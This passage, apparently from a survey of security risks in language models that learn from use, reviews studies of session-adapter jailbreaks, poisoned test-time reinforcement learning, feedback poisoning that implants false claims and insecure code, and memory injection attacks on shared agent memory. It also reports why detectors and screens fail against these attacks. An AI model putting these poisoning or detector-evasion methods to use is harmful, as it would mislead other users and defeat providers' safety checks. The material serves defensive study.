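A provider can inspect queries before the model learns from them, or inspect the weights afterwards. Feng and colleagues tested the first approach with Qwen3Guard, a model that labels unsafe text. It flagged all 100 attack sessions before the final request, on average at about the seventh query. By then the model had usually learned from several attack queries, but ending the session discards the adapter.

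The main text gives no false-alarm rate for harmless sessions, and the attacker didn't try to evade the screen, which hiding the harmful content might defeat. However, updating the model brought no consistent gain in the two tested attacks that avoid explicit harmful requests in the text the model learns from. An attacker may therefore struggle to write queries that pass the screen and still teach the model something useful, although two attacks aren't enough to establish this.

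Antonelli and colleagues had proposed checking the weights. Their detector measures perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. The provider keeps a private set of harmful questions with the beginnings of answers. For each pair $i$, it computes the fall in perplexity $D_i$ caused by training, and then

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } D_i}{\text{standard deviation of } D_i}$$

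A large $d$ means that harmful answers in general have become easier for the model to produce. In a held-out test on four models that had trained on examples, the detector caught every harmful training request and wrongly flagged at most 2% of benign ones. Antonelli and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows or guesses the private set could probably evade the detector.

The detector failed against the session attack even though the attacker knew nothing about the detector. On Qwen3-8B, it flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded under greedy decoding. Recalibrating its threshold didn't help. Feng and colleagues also tried checking each update separately, which flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of benign ones at the original threshold.

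Detection fails because the adapter has a narrow effect. Training on several harmful examples makes many harmful answers more likely, so perplexity falls across the reference set. The session attack, however, mainly affects one request, which a general reference set is unlikely to include. Stealthy attacks on image classifiers are hard to detect for the same reason.

### Reinforcement learning on unlabelled questions

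In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, and the service uses the most common answer as the label in place of the correct one. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches that label and 0 if it doesn't, and the service adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. This resembles pseudo-labelling in image classifiers and has the same weakness, since the most common answer earns a reward even when it is wrong.

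In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) had five small models learn at test time from competition maths problems mixed with other prompts. The attacker must be able to get prompts into the test data but doesn't need the weights or the correct answers. In the main tests, harmful prompts made up about 37% of the mixture. The table shows how often the models complied with held-out harmful prompts from JailbreakV-28k, a public collection.

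| Model | Before training | After harmful prompts mixed in | After harmless instructions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 27% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 4–5% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Harmful prompts usually made the models safer, because most of the models' answers to them were refusals and the majority answer earned the reward. Harmless instructions had the opposite effect, apparently because the models learned to comply with requests more generally. Ordinary users could therefore make such a model less safe without meaning to.

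Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Their conclusion fits the refusals better than the harmful answers. With prompts designed to defeat the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compliance fell from 90% to 88% during training. They suggest that harmful answers vary more in their final words, which the training procedure uses as the label, so the majority vote rewards them less consistently.

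Maths accuracy was always lower than after ordinary training, by as much as 14.6 percentage points. In one test with harmful prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 0%, compared with 14% after ordinary training. So an attacker who wanted to make the model worse for everyone could succeed even if the model also became more likely to refuse harmful requests. Such an attack is much closer to an indiscriminate attack on an image classifier than to a jailbreak.

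A stronger attack combined a harmful request and a maths problem in one prompt, so that the reward for the maths also reinforced compliance with the harmful request. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with held-out harmful prompts rose from 1% to 45%, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. But these combined prompts made up all of the test data, so the attacker in effect controlled everything the model learned from. When Khattar and colleagues built the combined prompts from a different set of harmful requests, compliance rose only slightly and then returned to its starting level.

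They also tried a simple filter that gives no reward unless the majority answer is a number. It worked against separate harmful prompts in the case they show, but failed against combined ones, which do produce a number.

### Training on everyone's feedback

Some services train a shared model on what users do with its answers. Cursor, for example, says it trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' interactions, with feedback arriving within an hour of a suggested edit. One person's feedback can then affect the answers other people get in separate sessions.

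In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false claim, then upvotes that claim. In a simulation, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. A 7-billion-parameter model's preference for a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% in two-option questions. The attack targeted one topic, and the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so by that measure it was also stealthy.

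The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answer. False claims about invented things and financial news didn't appear at ordinary volumes of malicious feedback, but they appeared in 16% of answers when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious. An insecure coding habit was easier to teach, and 200 malicious examples produced it in 60% of open-ended solutions. The model could probably already produce the insecure pattern, so the feedback only had to make it more frequent.

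The number of malicious examples seemed to matter more than their share. When 100 malicious examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news in 73% of two-option questions, compared with 34% without an attack. In the batch attacks on image classifiers, success depended mainly on the attacker's share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel a consistent false message because it concerns other subjects. Benign pictures, however, directly affect the same averages that the attacker is trying to shift.

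The training method also matters. They report effects of only 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers with a second method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. However, they describe these effects as comparable to the first method's.

### Memory shared between users

An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, can also learn without changing its weights, by storing past work and looking it up later. If $S_t$ is the stored memory, $x_t$ a request and $y_t$ the agent's output, a simplified version of the model in Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, is

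$$z_t = R(S_t, x_t), \qquad y_t = f(x_t, z_t), \qquad S_{t+1}=W(S_t,x_t,y_t)$$

The agent reads relevant entries $z_t$ from its memory, answers the request, and writes a new entry. In the repeated game for adapting classifiers, reading corresponds to choosing the weights that produce the answer, and writing corresponds to choosing the weights that the service keeps. A malicious entry can stay unused for weeks and then affect only the requests for which the agent retrieves it.

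*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants an agent to answer questions about a chosen subject, such as one patient, as if they were about another. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send queries and see outputs, but can't edit the agent's memory directly or read or alter other users' queries. Instead, the attacker sends queries that lead the agent to write misleading entries itself. The attack requires the agent to keep one memory for all users.

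Across medical, shopping and question-answering agents, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended misleading reasoning, and the attack then succeeded on 76.8% of later queries about the chosen subject. Performance on unrelated queries fell by less than 2 percentage points on average for the medical and shopping agents, but by 10 points for the question-answering agent.

The subject's name works like the trigger in Nguyen and Nguyen's attack on image classifiers, because it marks the victim's input even though the attacker never sees that input. A trigger has to be added to the victim's picture, but a doctor asking about a patient will include the patient's number anyway, so a targeted attack is possible without insider access or any tampering.

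Entries already in an agent's memory can greatly weaken the attack. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent whose memory held six legitimate entries, two of them about the chosen patient. Success fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94% to 0% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The test covered only one pair of patients and one final question, and the attacker sent two malicious queries, compared with 10 or 15 in the original study. Even so, it suggests that a patient with a long history in the system is harder to target than a new one. In the original study, adding entries about other subjects had mixed effects. Increasing benign queries from 25 to 100 cut success from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset, but success stayed above 80% on another and on the shopping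 task.

Shared memory can also cause errors without an attacker. Yang and colleagues had one user give an agent an instruction that was right for that user's task, such as that "last year" meant the past 12 months. The agent later applied such instructions to other users' requests, which changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of trials. The researchers chose instructions and later tasks that were likely to conflict, so these rates don't show how often this happens in normal use. Rewriting entries before storing them cut the rate from 57% to 6% for an agent in a Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% for one of the medical datasets, where the memory also contained program code.

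Detecting deliberate poisoning is harder because the entries can look like routine corrections. Dong and colleagues asked a language model to flag suspicious queries. With an instruction written for the medical attack, the model caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one medical dataset, but none of those against the shopping agent. With a general instruction, it caught 123 on the same medical dataset and wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. Sunil and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored entries for trustworthiness. A strict threshold could reject everything, and a loose one missed subtle attacks. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that existing defences against malicious instructions in an agent's input don't adequately cover memory poisoning, and that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to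 exploit.

### When reading other people's data helps

An insider who can read another person's private session learns confidential information, but can't use it to change that person's answers without write access to the session. Inside information could be more useful when users share an agent's memory. The agent retrieves entries that resemble the current request, so an insider who knew how doctors usually phrase their questions could write malicious queries to match. Dong and colleagues' attacker succeeds without this knowledge, and they don't measure how much it would help.

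Shared memory can also give an ordinary user some of an insider's access. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traces leaks between users to shared-memory searches returning someone else's entries. A provider could prevent this by giving each user a separate memory, but would lose the benefit of learning from many people. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents share reusable experience but keep personal preferences separate. This could limit what users learn about one another, but a poisoned entry about how to do a task would still be shared as reusable experience.

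Sessions may also be less private than they seem. If a user pastes in a web page or a stranger's document, and the service learns from the whole query, its author can influence that user's adapter without access to the session. Feng and colleagues don't test this case. The attack would again harm someone other than the attacker, but the attacker would have to guess what the user was going to ask next.
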